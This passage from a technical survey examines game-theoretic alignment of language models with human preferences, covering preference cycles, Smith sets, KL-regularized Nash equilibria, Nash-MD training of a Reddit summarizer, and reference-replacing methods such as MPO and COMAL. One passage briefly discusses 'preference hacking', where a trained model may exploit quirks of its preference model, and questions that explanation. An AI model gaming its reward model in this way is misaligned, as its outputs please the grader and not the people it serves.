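A user who asks a question once sees one draw from the policy, not the mixture. In the earlier population of three people with full rankings, which produces the same win rates up to a relabeling, each person has a different favorite and a different last choice. A model that always gave the same answer would give one person their favorite, another their second choice and the third their last choice. A model that mixed the three answers equally would give each person their favorite, second choice and last choice a third of the time each.

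On average, then, people do equally well under both policies. Mixing only stops the same person from getting the worst answer every time, which is fairer if people ask many questions. It does not give each person the answer they like, because that would require a prompt that reveals something about the user. Whichever answer a user sees, two thirds of people would have preferred one particular other answer.

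Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, describe mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, if no two answers tie and there is no Condorcet winner, the unpenalized equilibrium mixes at least three answers. But this protects minorities only when the majorities form a cycle. If there are only two answers and 51 per cent of people prefer one, the unpenalized equilibrium never gives the answer that the other 49 per cent prefer.

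Changing the payoff may not fix this. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no smooth, learnable payoff based on the pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy reflecting the whole range of people's preferences, even when those preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

### How common cycles are

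Liu and colleagues also estimate how often cycles should occur. For three answers, they divide an imaginary population at random among the six possible rankings and find a cycle in about 6 per cent of cases. They prove that as the number of answers grows, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero. With three raters, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers.

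These theorems hold the number of raters fixed while the number of answers grows. Each rater draws a ranking at random from the Luce model, in which an answer with a higher weight tends to be ranked higher. Under this model, the chance that a random person prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which allows no cycles, so the cycles in the theorems come from asking only a few people. The theorems give good reason to expect cycles in a small sample of raters, but they are weak evidence that a whole population's preferences form cycles.

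A cycle also matters less if some other answer beats everything in it. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers. Three form a cycle, and the fourth beats each of them, winning 51 to 53 per cent of the time. At the equilibrium without a penalty, the model always gives the fourth answer.

### Smith sets and maximal lotteries

Even when there is no Condorcet winner, there is a smallest group of answers that each beat every answer outside the group. Voting theorists call this the Smith set. It contains all three answers in the three-answer cycle, and only the Condorcet winner when there is one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Smith set is a more useful idea for language models than the Condorcet winner. No single summary of the French Revolution is likely to beat every other possible summary, but a majority might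 prefer any summary in a certain group to any summary outside it.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats on average, where an option's margin over a rival is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the rival. Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), point out that they are the equilibrium strategies of a zero-sum game whose payoffs are these margins. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the preference game without a penalty has the same solution if indifferent people choose at random. The margin is then twice the win rate minus one, so the two games reward the same choices. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), machine-learning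 researchers also call this solution the von Neumann winner.

The unpenalized equilibrium always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one. If no two answers tie, it gives only answers in the Smith set. If there are ties, a policy that always gives one answer is an equilibrium exactly when no other answer beats it, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) states for maximal lotteries. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), maximal lotteries are the only method with both of these properties: if two separate groups of voters would accept the same lottery, so would the combined group, and replacing an option with several near-copies gives them the same total probability the original had.

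Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested some of these properties by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favorite color. They sampled 2,048 comparisons from an invented population in which 40 per cent of people rank red first, green second and blue last, and 60 per cent rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the Condorcet winner, because 60 per cent of people prefer it to red and 60 per cent prefer it to green. But red wins more comparisons overall, because everyone prefers it to green. The model trained on a reward almost always answered red, while the model trained on the preference game almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, both models answered blue, so the reward-trained model's answer depended on whether the options included a color that nobody ranks first.

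In a population whose preferences formed a cycle, the game-trained model gave each color about a third of the time, and the reward-trained model settled on green. This result is less informative than the one for blue because the researchers increased a bonus for random answers when they trained on the game, to make the model explore. Such a bonus favors an equal mixture whatever people prefer. They also set the KL penalty at the start of training to zero for both models.

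### What a positive temperature removes

The regularized equilibrium gives some probability to every answer that the reference gives, so it cannot satisfy the Smith-set guarantee unless the reference already does. For example, a fourth answer, D, that loses to A, B and C with probability 2/3 each is outside the Smith set. If the reference gives D 90 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally among A, B and C, the equilibrium gives D 63 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1, 24 per cent at τ = 0.05 and about one time in two million at τ = 0.01.

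Not all penalties share this feature of the KL penalty. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, use a similar game to choose the best AI agents for a given prompt, and treat every agent with a positive share in the equilibrium as a winner. They suggest a penalty on squared probabilities, which can reduce an agent's share to exactly zero.

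The Condorcet guarantee also fails, even when the reference is unbiased. For the five people who ranked the colors, with a reference that gives each color a third of the time, the equilibrium at τ = 1 gives red 37 per cent of the time, blue 36 per cent and green 27 per cent. Blue overtakes red only when τ is below about 0.43, and reaches 64 per cent at τ = 0.1. At high temperatures the opponent stays close to the reference, so a color's share depends mainly on how often it beats the reference's mixture, and red does so more often than blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduce a proof that Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers by the same kind of average. The regularized game therefore shares this weakness with reward models at high temperatures, but loses it as τ falls.

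The KL penalty especially weakens the effect of small majorities. In the four-answer example from Liu and colleagues, the fourth answer beats the others by one to three percentage points. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives that answer 29 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent without the penalty.

The penalty therefore changes how accurate the preference model needs to be. Shi and colleagues use a general function to turn win probabilities into payoffs, and ask which functions preserve the guarantees when there is no penalty. For the Condorcet guarantee, the only requirements are that the payoff for losing a majority comparison is lower than the payoff for a tie, and that the payoff for winning one is at least as high as for a tie. A preference model could therefore output 51 per cent where the true figure is 90 per cent, and the equilibrium would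 still give the Condorcet winner. For Smith sets, if the function is continuous at one half, the payoffs for winning and losing must also be equally far above and below the payoff for a tie. The log-odds used in reward models meet this condition, but several preference models in use may not, because they do not ensure that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one.

With a positive τ, the equilibrium depends on differences in win rate divided by τ, so getting the majorities right is no longer enough. An error of 5 percentage points in the difference between two answers' win rates changes their odds by a factor of about 1.6 at τ = 0.1 and about 150 at τ = 0.01.

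At least one guarantee holds at every temperature, though in a weaker form. *Distortion* measures how far, in the worst case, a rule can fall short of the best average welfare when it uses people's comparisons but not how strongly they feel. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the maximal lottery has essentially the smallest distortion possible for a rule that uses only anonymous comparisons generated by the Bradley–Terry formula. The regularized equilibrium keeps the same bound for any reference and any τ, but only relative to policies whose KL divergence from the reference is no larger than its own. If all of those policies are poor, the bound allows a poor result.

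### One answer in two wordings

Extra wordings give an answer no extra weight in the preference game if the reference splits its probability among them, and the fixed-point formula shows why. Suppose the reference gives an answer y with probability μ(y). Now split y into several paraphrases that people find equally good, and divide μ(y) among them in any proportions. Every paraphrase has the same win rate against the equilibrium as y had, so adding up the fixed-point formula over the paraphrases gives

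Σ μ(y_i) exp(P(y_i ≻ π*)/τ) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

This is the same weight as before the split. The other answers also keep their win rates, because those depend only on the paraphrases' total share. The old equilibrium, with y's share divided among the paraphrases in the same proportions as μ(y), therefore satisfies the new formula. Because the equilibrium is unique, this is the solution at every temperature.

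A plain logit rule lacks this protection, because its uniform reference changes whenever someone adds a wording. In the symmetric cycle at τ = 0.1, listing A in two wordings raises its total share from 33 to 42 per cent. B, which beats A, rises to 35 per cent, and C falls to 23 per cent. The effect is larger at high temperatures, with A reaching about 50 per cent at τ = 1. It disappears as τ approaches zero, because the unpenalized equilibrium is a maximal lottery, which copies do not affect.

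Maura-Rivero and colleagues discuss a similar case in which people choose between *cat*, *feline* and *dog*. Adding *feline* should take probability from *cat* and leave the probability of *dog* unchanged. A language model's probabilities over all strings sum to one, so thinking of a new paraphrase doesn't give it any more weight. But if the reference model readily produces thousands of variants of one answer, their combined probability counts in that answer's favor.

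### Answers that divide people

All these guarantees concern the average win rate, which does not show how much people disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of people always prefer one answer to its rivals and the other 40 per cent always prefer the rivals, while every person prefers a second answer to those same rivals six times in ten. Both answers have a win rate of 60 per cent against the rivals. If they also tie with each other, the equilibrium multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor at any temperature, even though the first answer displeases the same 40 per cent of people every time.

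Horwitz and colleagues start from this problem and propose *risk-sensitive preference games*, which replace the average in each player's payoff with a measure that puts more weight on bad outcomes. One such measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst quarter. Another, entropic risk, counts all outcomes but gives exponentially more weight to the bad ones. The fixed-point formula stays the same except that a risk-adjusted win rate replaces the ordinary one, and a single model can still learn by playing against itself. Horwitz and colleagues prove that their main algorithm converges quickly if the distortion from the risk measure is at most half of the temperature τ, so this guarantee requires a higher temperature when risk aversion is strong.

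In the main version, the risk concerns which answer the opponent gives. Suppose one answer always beats half of the opponent's answers and always loses to the other half, while a second answer wins half the time against each of them. Both average a 50 per cent win rate, but the first wins 0 per cent against the worst quarter of opposing answers and the second wins 50 per cent. At τ = 0.1, the adjustment multiplies the odds in favor of the second answer by exp(5), or about 148.

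But this version does not separate the divisive answer from the acceptable one. The preference model averages over people before the risk measure is applied, so the two answers still have identical win rates against every rival. Telling them apart would require applying the risk measure to the raters. The general framework allows this, as well as risk over prompts or groups, but Horwitz and colleagues concentrate on risk over opponents.

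The researchers tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers that records which answer is more helpful and rates the harm in each on three levels of severity. They compared risk-neutral training with versions that used entropic risk or conditional value at risk, starting from the same fine-tuned model each time. A trained model won a comparison only if a language-model judge preferred its answer and a separate harm model rated that answer as safer. The opponents were five versions of the starting model, which differed in how randomly they chose words, and three models from other families. The four sets of test prompts were random prompts, prompts on which the more helpful answer was not the safer one, prompts with severe safety problems, and prompts with mild ones.

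The best version used entropic risk. On the hardest eighth of the random prompts, it won 37.1 per cent of comparisons, against 27.1 per cent for the risk-neutral version of the same training method. The corresponding figures were 40.3 and 33.8 per cent on prompts where helpfulness and safety conflicted, 60.9 and 57.2 per cent on severe prompts, and 53.6 and 50.8 per cent on mild ones. Against the other trained models on random prompts, it also matched or beat risk-neutral training on average preference.

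The results are more mixed than Horwitz and colleagues suggest when they call the gains consistent. The 10-point gain on random prompts came with reported spreads of 9.5 and 12.3 points, and the evaluation used 100 samples. On the hardest quarter of prompts, only one of the five risk-sensitive versions beat the strongest risk-neutral baseline on all four sets. Its average gain was 5.0 points, while the other four gained between 0.2 and 2.0 points. The shortfall partly reflects the choice of baseline. One version used a different training algorithm, extragradient, and on the hardest eighth of prompts it beat the risk-neutral model trained the same way on all four sets.

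The researchers also tried two versions that weighted groups of prompts by severity of harm. These did a few points worse on random prompts than the versions with risk over opponents. Neither version grouped the raters, so the experiments do not show whether a risk-sensitive game would lead a model to avoid answers that divide people.

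## A summarization model trained with Nash-MD

The games with two or three answers are small enough to solve with a calculator. A language model can produce too many answers to list, so we have to approach the equilibrium by training the policy in small steps. Nash-MD is an algorithm for this training, and Munos and colleagues used a version of it in 2023 to train a model that summarizes Reddit posts.

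### Mirror descent and the Nash-MD step

Ordinary gradient ascent adds a small step in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. This works poorly for probabilities, because a step can make one negative. Mirror descent (the "MD" in the name) instead moves to the policy that maximizes the payoff minus a penalty for moving away from the old one. If the penalty is a KL divergence, the update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × its win rate) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

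This rule alone would gradually lose track of the reference policy. Nash-MD therefore starts each step by mixing the current policy π_t with μ:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ)

This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the two probabilities and gives the reference a weight of ητ. The algorithm then takes a mirror descent step from the mixture, with the mixture also serving as the opponent:

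π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m_t))

Taking logarithms and combining the two lines gives

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ [log μ(y) + P(y ≻ m_t)/τ] + constant

Up to a constant, the expression in square brackets is the logarithm of the best reply to the mixture. So each step moves the policy a fraction ητ of the way toward that best reply, on a logarithmic scale. In the three-answer cycle, partial moves like these were needed at low temperatures because full moves overshot.

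In the two-answer game at τ = 0.1, Nash-MD with η = 1 raises the preferred answer's probability from 10 per cent to 12 per cent after one step and 29 per cent after ten. After thirty steps it reaches 43 per cent, close to the equilibrium value of 45 per cent.

### The convergence bound

Munos and colleagues prove that every step satisfies

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) + 2η²

The proof explains why the opponent is the mixture and not the current policy. With the mixture as opponent, the win rates and the KL penalties combine into η times the difference between ½ and the penalized payoff of π* against m_t. Since π* earns at least ½ against every opponent in the penalized game, this term is never positive and one can drop it. The 2η² that remains is the cost of taking steps of finite size. If η stays fixed, the bound stops falling at 2η/τ, so η has to shrink. With η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)),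 the result after T steps is

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1))

The bound does not depend on the number of possible answers or on how rare they are under the reference, which is an advantage for text. Munos and colleagues contrast it with the guarantee for a related method that handles multi-turn conversations and plays against the current policy. That guarantee weakens as the reference's smallest nonzero probability shrinks.

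The bound is weak when τ is small because it has τ² in the denominator. At τ = 0.008, the value used for the summarizer, the bound is 125,000/(T+1), which is still 12.5 nats after 10,000 steps. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees that the probability of any group of answers is within 10 percentage points of its equilibrium value. The bound guarantees a divergence this small after 40,000 steps at τ = 0.1, but only after 6.25 million at τ = 0.008. Actual convergence can be much faster. In the two-answer game, the first step of this schedule has ητ = 1 and reaches the equilibrium exactly.

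The bound also covers only one direction of the KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues point out that limiting how much an opponent could gain in the penalized game requires bounding KL(π_T, π*) as well, and they know of no such bound for Nash-MD.

### Keeping only the final policy

Many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all the policies they produce will converge. In fictitious play, for example, each new policy is a best reply to the average of the earlier ones. In standard mirror descent, the average also converges, but the current policy may keep circling the equilibrium.

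The average policy is three numbers in a game with three answers, but averaging language model policies means keeping every past model and picking one at random to answer each prompt. A model with 3 billion parameters takes about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving one at each of 10,000 steps would require about 60 terabytes. The bound for Nash-MD applies to the final policy, so training needs only the current model and the reference.

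Munos and colleagues also tried Nash-EMA, which imitates averaging with fewer computing resources. The opponent is a single network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of past parameters. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so this network only roughly resembles a mixture of the past policies.

### From a table to a neural network

The theorem assumes a tabular policy, which has a separately adjustable probability for each answer, and exact win rates. A language model has neither. The version for language models is Nash-MD-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient. For each prompt, the current model generates an answer y, the opponent generates y', and a preference model compares them. Training then makes y more likely if

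P(y ≻ y') − ½ − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. An answer that the model already gives far more often than the reference does must therefore win by a larger margin to gain further.

Nash-MD-PG takes one gradient step where the tabular algorithm, Nash-MD, solves for the best new policy. It also mixes the two models one token at a time, because normalizing a mixture over whole answers would require a sum over every possible string. This produces a different distribution from mixing over whole answers. Suppose both models start an answer with either of two words half the time. After the first word, the models agree completely. After the second, there are two possible continuations, and one model chooses the first continuation 90 per cent of the time while the other chooses it 10 per cent of the time. An equal geometric mixture over whole answers would start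 with the second word 37.5 per cent of the time, because it favors answers on which the models agree. Mixing token by token would still start with it 50 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues leave the analysis of this difference to future work.

Nash-MD-PG also fixes β, the weight on the reference in the mixture. In the theorem this weight is ητ, which shrinks toward zero and reaches 0.125 by step 14. With a fixed β, even perfect training leads to a policy that is the best reply to its own mixture with the reference, which is generally not π*. In the three-answer cycle, with τ = 0.01 and a reference that gives A 80 per cent of the time, the equilibrium gives A, B and C 34, 37 and 29 per cent of the time. With β = 0.125, the policy settles at 28, 42 and 30 per cent. With β = 1, the opponent is the reference itself, and the policy gives B more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so C beats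 it in two comparisons out of three.

At β = 0 the algorithm is self-play against the current model. Its fixed point is π*, but training is not guaranteed to reach it. Intermediate values of β make the target somewhat less accurate but may make training steadier.

### The summarization experiment

The data came from TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. Munos and colleagues trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. On held-out comparisons, it agreed with the human raters about 78 per cent of the time at its peak, while a reward model of the same size reached about 76 per cent. For the summarizer, they fine-tuned a smaller model from the same family, T5X, on example summaries. This supervised model was both the starting point for Nash-MD training and the reference model.

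"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tried four values of τ and chose 0.008 for all the game-based methods. For the baseline trained on the reward model, it tried five values and chose 0.05. The two penalties differ less in strength than in τ, because reward gaps are larger than preference margins. Training ran for 10,000 steps with every method.

The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, which read a post and two summaries and picked the better summary. Each win rate comes from 2,000 samples, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The table below shows the win rate of the trained model in each row against the opponent in each column, whereas the original table shows the column model's win rate against the row model.

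| Reference's weight in the opponent (β) | Win rate over supervised model | Over reward-trained model | Over self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (best response) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

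Nearly every model beat the supervised model, so the first column is little help in judging which method is best. The reward-trained model had the highest win rate there, at 99.0 per cent. The model with β = 0.125 beat all 13 other models in the study. Its narrowest win was against the β = 0.375 model, at 53.0 per cent. The four Nash-EMA models won between 32 and 51 per cent of comparisons with the reward-trained model.

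Munos and colleagues conclude that values of β from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently outperform both self-play and best response. The advantage over best response is large, but the advantage over self-play is less consistent. At β = 0.25 it is only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. They report one trained model per setting, and the better results at the values of β on either side suggest that chance differences between training runs matter here.

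The researchers also warn against concluding from the table that game-based training is better than reward-based training, because the two approaches rely on different learned models, whose quality affects the outcome, and the researchers did not tune each method thoroughly. They wanted to show that the game-based approach works on a real language model. A second set of results supports their caution. Self-play beat the reward-trained model 74 per cent of the time when the judge was the T5X preference model used in training, but 49 per cent of the time when the judge was PaLM 2. For β = 0.125 the figures were 77 and 60 per cent. Much of the game-based methods' apparent advantage was therefore specific to the preference model used to train them.

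### What the win rates leave open

The best-response model was trained only to beat the supervised model, yet it did so less often than any other trained model. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", meaning that it exploited quirks of the preference model. If so, it should have done well when that preference model was the judge, but it came last there too, with a win rate of 93.3 per cent compared with 98.6 per cent for β = 0.125.

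Another possibility is that the other models moved farther from the reference. An exact best response gives up wins that cost too much in penalty, and at τ = 0.008 a gain of 5.3 points is worth a move of up to 6.6 nats. One would need the KL divergences to tell, and the study does not report them. (The caption describes these win rates as already including the penalty. That cannot be true of the full penalty, because at τ = 0.008 no policy could then score above about 96 per cent against the reference.)

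The same divergences would help show how close the best model came to π*. By the win-rate identity, the two divergences must add up to about 61 nats for an equilibrium policy that beats the reference 98.6 per cent of the time at τ = 0.008.

The researchers also did not train new opponents to exploit the finished models, which would have tested the guarantee more directly than a tournament among 14 models. They used no human judges for the final comparisons, and did not examine whether the model varied its summaries on posts where people's preferences form a cycle. The experiment shows that Nash-MD-PG can produce a much better summarizer than the one it started from, but it does not show that the summarizer plays the equilibrium.

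### Later measurements of the gap

Zhou and colleagues measured the distance to equilibrium directly in random games with 10 answers, where they could compute how much an opponent could gain. Even with exact win rates and a tabular policy, Nash-MD approached the equilibrium quickly but stopped improving before reaching it, which is consistent with the 2η/τ term when the learning rate is fixed. Nash-MD-PG converged only when τ was large.

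Zhou and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF at τ = 0.1, once with Nash-MD-PG and once with a regression loss that follows the tabular Nash-MD update more closely. At their best, the regression version beat the reference 72.9 per cent of the time and Nash-MD-PG 55.2 per cent. The same preference model was used for training and evaluation, so its errors cannot explain the difference. Tuning might explain part of it, since both versions used the same learning rate but sampled their training answers differently. They also found a bug in TRL, a widely used software library, and corrected it for their own runs. The bug made TRL's Nash-MD trainer sample from the wrong policy when users trained only a small set of added parameters.

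Tiapkin and colleagues note that a network's payoff is not a concave function of its parameters, so gradient training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium without further assumptions. In their small games with neural policies, the amount an opponent could gain rose and fell during training for every earlier method they tested, including Nash-MD. A model from the final step can therefore be worse than one from an earlier step. They left Nash-MD out of their test on a 4-billion-parameter model because sampling from the geometric mixture was too slow, and they estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours. Nash-MD saves the storage that averaging would need, but generating each token of the opponent's answer requires running both the current model and the reference.

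*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) avoids training altogether. The method draws 64 answers to each prompt from an unchanged model, compares every pair with a preference model, and solves the resulting game exactly by linear programming. It then samples its answer from that equilibrium. The game has no KL penalty, so the starting model affects the result only through the 64 answers it supplies. On 100 TL;DR prompts, with a language model as judge and draws counting as half a win, the method had a 73.5 per cent win rate against the dataset's own summaries. The unchanged model's win rate was 62.9 per cent, and a version trained with DPO did about as well as the new method.

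Hosseini and colleagues prove that an opponent can gain at most the preference model's error multiplied by a measure of how poorly the starting model covers the possible answers. For a finite set of answers, that measure is one divided by the smallest probability the model gives any of them. For 200-token answers, it is so large that the guarantee is uninformative for ordinary text. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot recover good answers that the starting model almost never gives.

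Their method provides a practical test of a trained model. By the earlier bound, a rival that submits one of 64 answers drawn from the reference can beat the equilibrium at most 53.3 per cent of the time at τ = 0.008. If a summarizer trained at that temperature loses to such a rival more often, as judged by its own preference model, it has not reached the equilibrium.

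## Training methods that move or replace the reference

Even perfect training against a fixed reference ends at the regularized equilibrium π*, which some other policies beat more than half the time. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, object to the penalty because it gives up the guaranteed win rate of at least 50 per cent that was a main attraction of the preference game. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, add that the solution of a penalized game may not accurately reflect what people prefer. Both groups replace the reference during training, so that the pull toward the original model fades. Other researchers keep the reference and look for more reliable ways to reach π*.

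### What happens as the temperature falls

Let ν be any Nash equilibrium of the game without the penalty, restricted to answers the reference can give. It wins at least half the time against every policy, including π*. Putting ν into the win-rate identity therefore gives

KL(ν, μ) ≥ KL(π*, μ) + KL(ν, π*)

The last term is never negative, so π* is never farther from the reference than ν is. It also follows that KL(ν, π*) is no larger than KL(ν, μ), so π* is at least as close to every unregularized equilibrium as the reference is.

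Lowering the temperature always moves the equilibrium farther from the reference, or leaves it where it was. To see this, let π1 and π2 be the equilibria at temperatures τ1 and τ2, with τ1 the higher. Apply the identity to each policy as a rival of the other. The two win rates add up to one, which leaves

(τ1 − τ2) [KL(π2, μ) − KL(π1, μ)] = τ1 KL(π2, π1) + τ2 KL(π1, π2)

The right-hand side is never negative, so π2 is at least as far from the reference as π1.

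As τ falls to zero, π* approaches the unregularized equilibrium nearest to μ, meaning the equilibrium ν with the smallest KL(ν, μ). With finitely many answers, KL(π, μ) cannot exceed the logarithm of one over the reference's smallest probability. No rival can gain more than τ times this bound against π*, and that product goes to zero, so π* can only approach unregularized equilibria. Since π* is also never farther from μ than any of those equilibria, it must approach the nearest one. There is only one nearest equilibrium, because the equilibria form a convex set and KL divergence is strictly convex.

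If the unregularized game has a single equilibrium, the reference does not affect the limit. If it has several, the reference determines which one is the limit. Suppose answers A and B tie and each beats C 70 per cent of the time. Any mixture of A and B is then an equilibrium. If the reference gives A 10 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 60 per cent, the limiting policy gives A 25 per cent of the time and B 75 per cent.

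The starting model can determine which equilibrium training reaches, even without a penalty. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study optimistic multiplicative weights, which repeatedly makes answers with high win rates more likely and uses the latest win rates to anticipate the opponent's next move. They prove that this method converges to the equilibrium nearest to the starting policy, by the same measure of distance. If training starts from μ, this is the policy that π* approaches as τ falls.

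The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. This is a strong assumption for text, and it fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner or some answer loses to all the others. The method also converges quickly only after a burn-in period, and the bound on that period grows with at least the sixth power of 1/p, where p is the smallest equilibrium probability. For an equal mixture of 100 answers, p is 1/100 and that factor alone is 10¹².

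### Replacing the reference with the current policy

Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) keeps τ fixed and changes the reference, which Wang and colleagues call the magnet. The ideal version solves the penalized game with the original reference, then solves it repeatedly, using each solution as the next reference. By the inequality above, each replacement brings the policy closer to the unregularized equilibria. The process can stop only when a reference is its own regularized equilibrium. If that reference gives every answer some probability, then every answer wins exactly half the time against it, so it is an unregularized equilibrium.

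Multiplying the fixed-point formulas for n rounds together shows how the pull fades:

π_n(y) ∝ μ(y) exp([P(y ≻ π_1) + … + P(y ≻ π_n)]/τ)

When each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, the original reference probability enters the final policy only once, while the win rates from every round add up. In the two-answer game where 70 per cent of people prefer A, n rounds at temperature τ give the same policy as one round at τ/n. At τ = 0.1, A's probability rises from 10 per cent to 45, 86, 98 and 99.7 per cent over four rounds.

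In the three-answer cycle, the policy spirals toward the equal mixture. The table starts from the reference that gives A 80 per cent of the time and uses τ = 0.1. The last column is the KL divergence from the equal mixture to the policy, in nats.

| Round | A | B (beats A) | C (beats B) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
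| 2 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The distance falls every round, but the individual probabilities can move away from 1/3 before they return to it. A designer who stopped after the third round would have a model that outputs B more than half the time, even though C beats B in two out of three comparisons.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues use the same loop in COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm). They prove that the distance to an equilibrium never increases, for any τ, and that the policy converges if some equilibrium gives positive probability to every answer the reference can give. Under this assumption, we can also work out where it converges, because every unregularized equilibrium ties with every policy. By the win-rate identity, each round then reduces the distance to all of these equilibria by the same amount,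 so the one nearest to the original reference stays nearest and the policy converges to it. π* approaches the same policy when the reference stays fixed and τ falls to zero.

The idea comes from research on games with hidden information, such as poker and Stratego. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm, Regularized Nash Dynamics, that periodically resets its reference in this way and converges to a Nash equilibrium, whereas a related method with a fixed reference is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium. *NashPG* (2025) adds the same update to an ordinary policy gradient method.

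### Magnetic preference optimization in practice

Nobody can solve each game exactly for a language model, and it is hard to tell when training has come close to a solution. Wang and colleagues therefore copy the current model into both the reference and the opponent after a fixed number of training steps. Each exact step on a tabular policy divides the KL divergence to the current regularized equilibrium by at least 1 + ητ, where η is the learning rate. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of references converges to an unregularized equilibrium, but they do not bound the number of replacements needed.

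Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B for three rounds on safety prompts. A separate cost model scored the answers, giving safer answers lower scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the average cost fell from 6.37 before training to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after successive rounds. GPT-4o preferred the final model's answers to the starting model's in 79.5 per cent of comparisons and the starting model's in 9.6 per cent, with ties in the rest. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play gave a cost of −4.18, and GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's answers in only 30.1 per cent of comparisons. They conclude that training against a fixed opponent overfits to that opponent.

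In another comparison, they kept the reference fixed throughout and got clearly worse results. They take this as support for the theory, since a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium. But replacing the reference three times also weakens the penalty. In the two-answer game, it has the same effect as dividing τ by three, so a fixed reference with a lower τ might have done as well. The experiment also does not show that the final policy was closer to a Nash equilibrium, because the cost model measures safety, not how much a rival could gain.

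The gains in general abilities were much smaller. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds on 30,000 prompts. Its average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six difficult benchmarks, rose from 33.16 to 33.95, but its score on one of them, a test of multistep reasoning, fell from 42.32 to 40.87.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues tested convergence in a game with three answers. Of the methods they compared, only COMAL had a final policy that reached the equilibrium. They also trained Qwen2-1.5B on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset for up to 42 rounds. COMAL won more than half of its comparisons with each baseline, including iterative methods with a fixed reference.

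### Adding a second pull

Tiapkin and colleagues use the proximal point method to reach the regularized equilibrium itself. They keep the original reference μ and add a second penalty for leaving the previous policy π_k. The player choosing π now receives

P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) − (τ/η) KL(π, π_k)

plus the opponent's penalties, which do not affect the choice. Here η is a step size. The solution becomes π_{k+1}, and the process repeats. Once the policy stops changing, the second penalty exerts no pull, so the policy must be π*.

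The second penalty makes each game easier to solve. Together, the two penalties act like a single penalty with temperature τ(1 + 1/η) and a geometric mixture of μ and π_k as the reference. With η = 0.1, the temperature is 11τ and μ has a weight of one eleventh in the mixture. In the two-answer game, each step then moves A's log-odds one eleventh of the way to their equilibrium value.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from π* to the current policy shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + η/2 per step, down to a floor that depends on how accurately one solves each game. For a neural policy trained by plain self-play, they could prove convergence only if τ was high enough for that network. The second penalty removes this condition, but other assumptions about the network remain.

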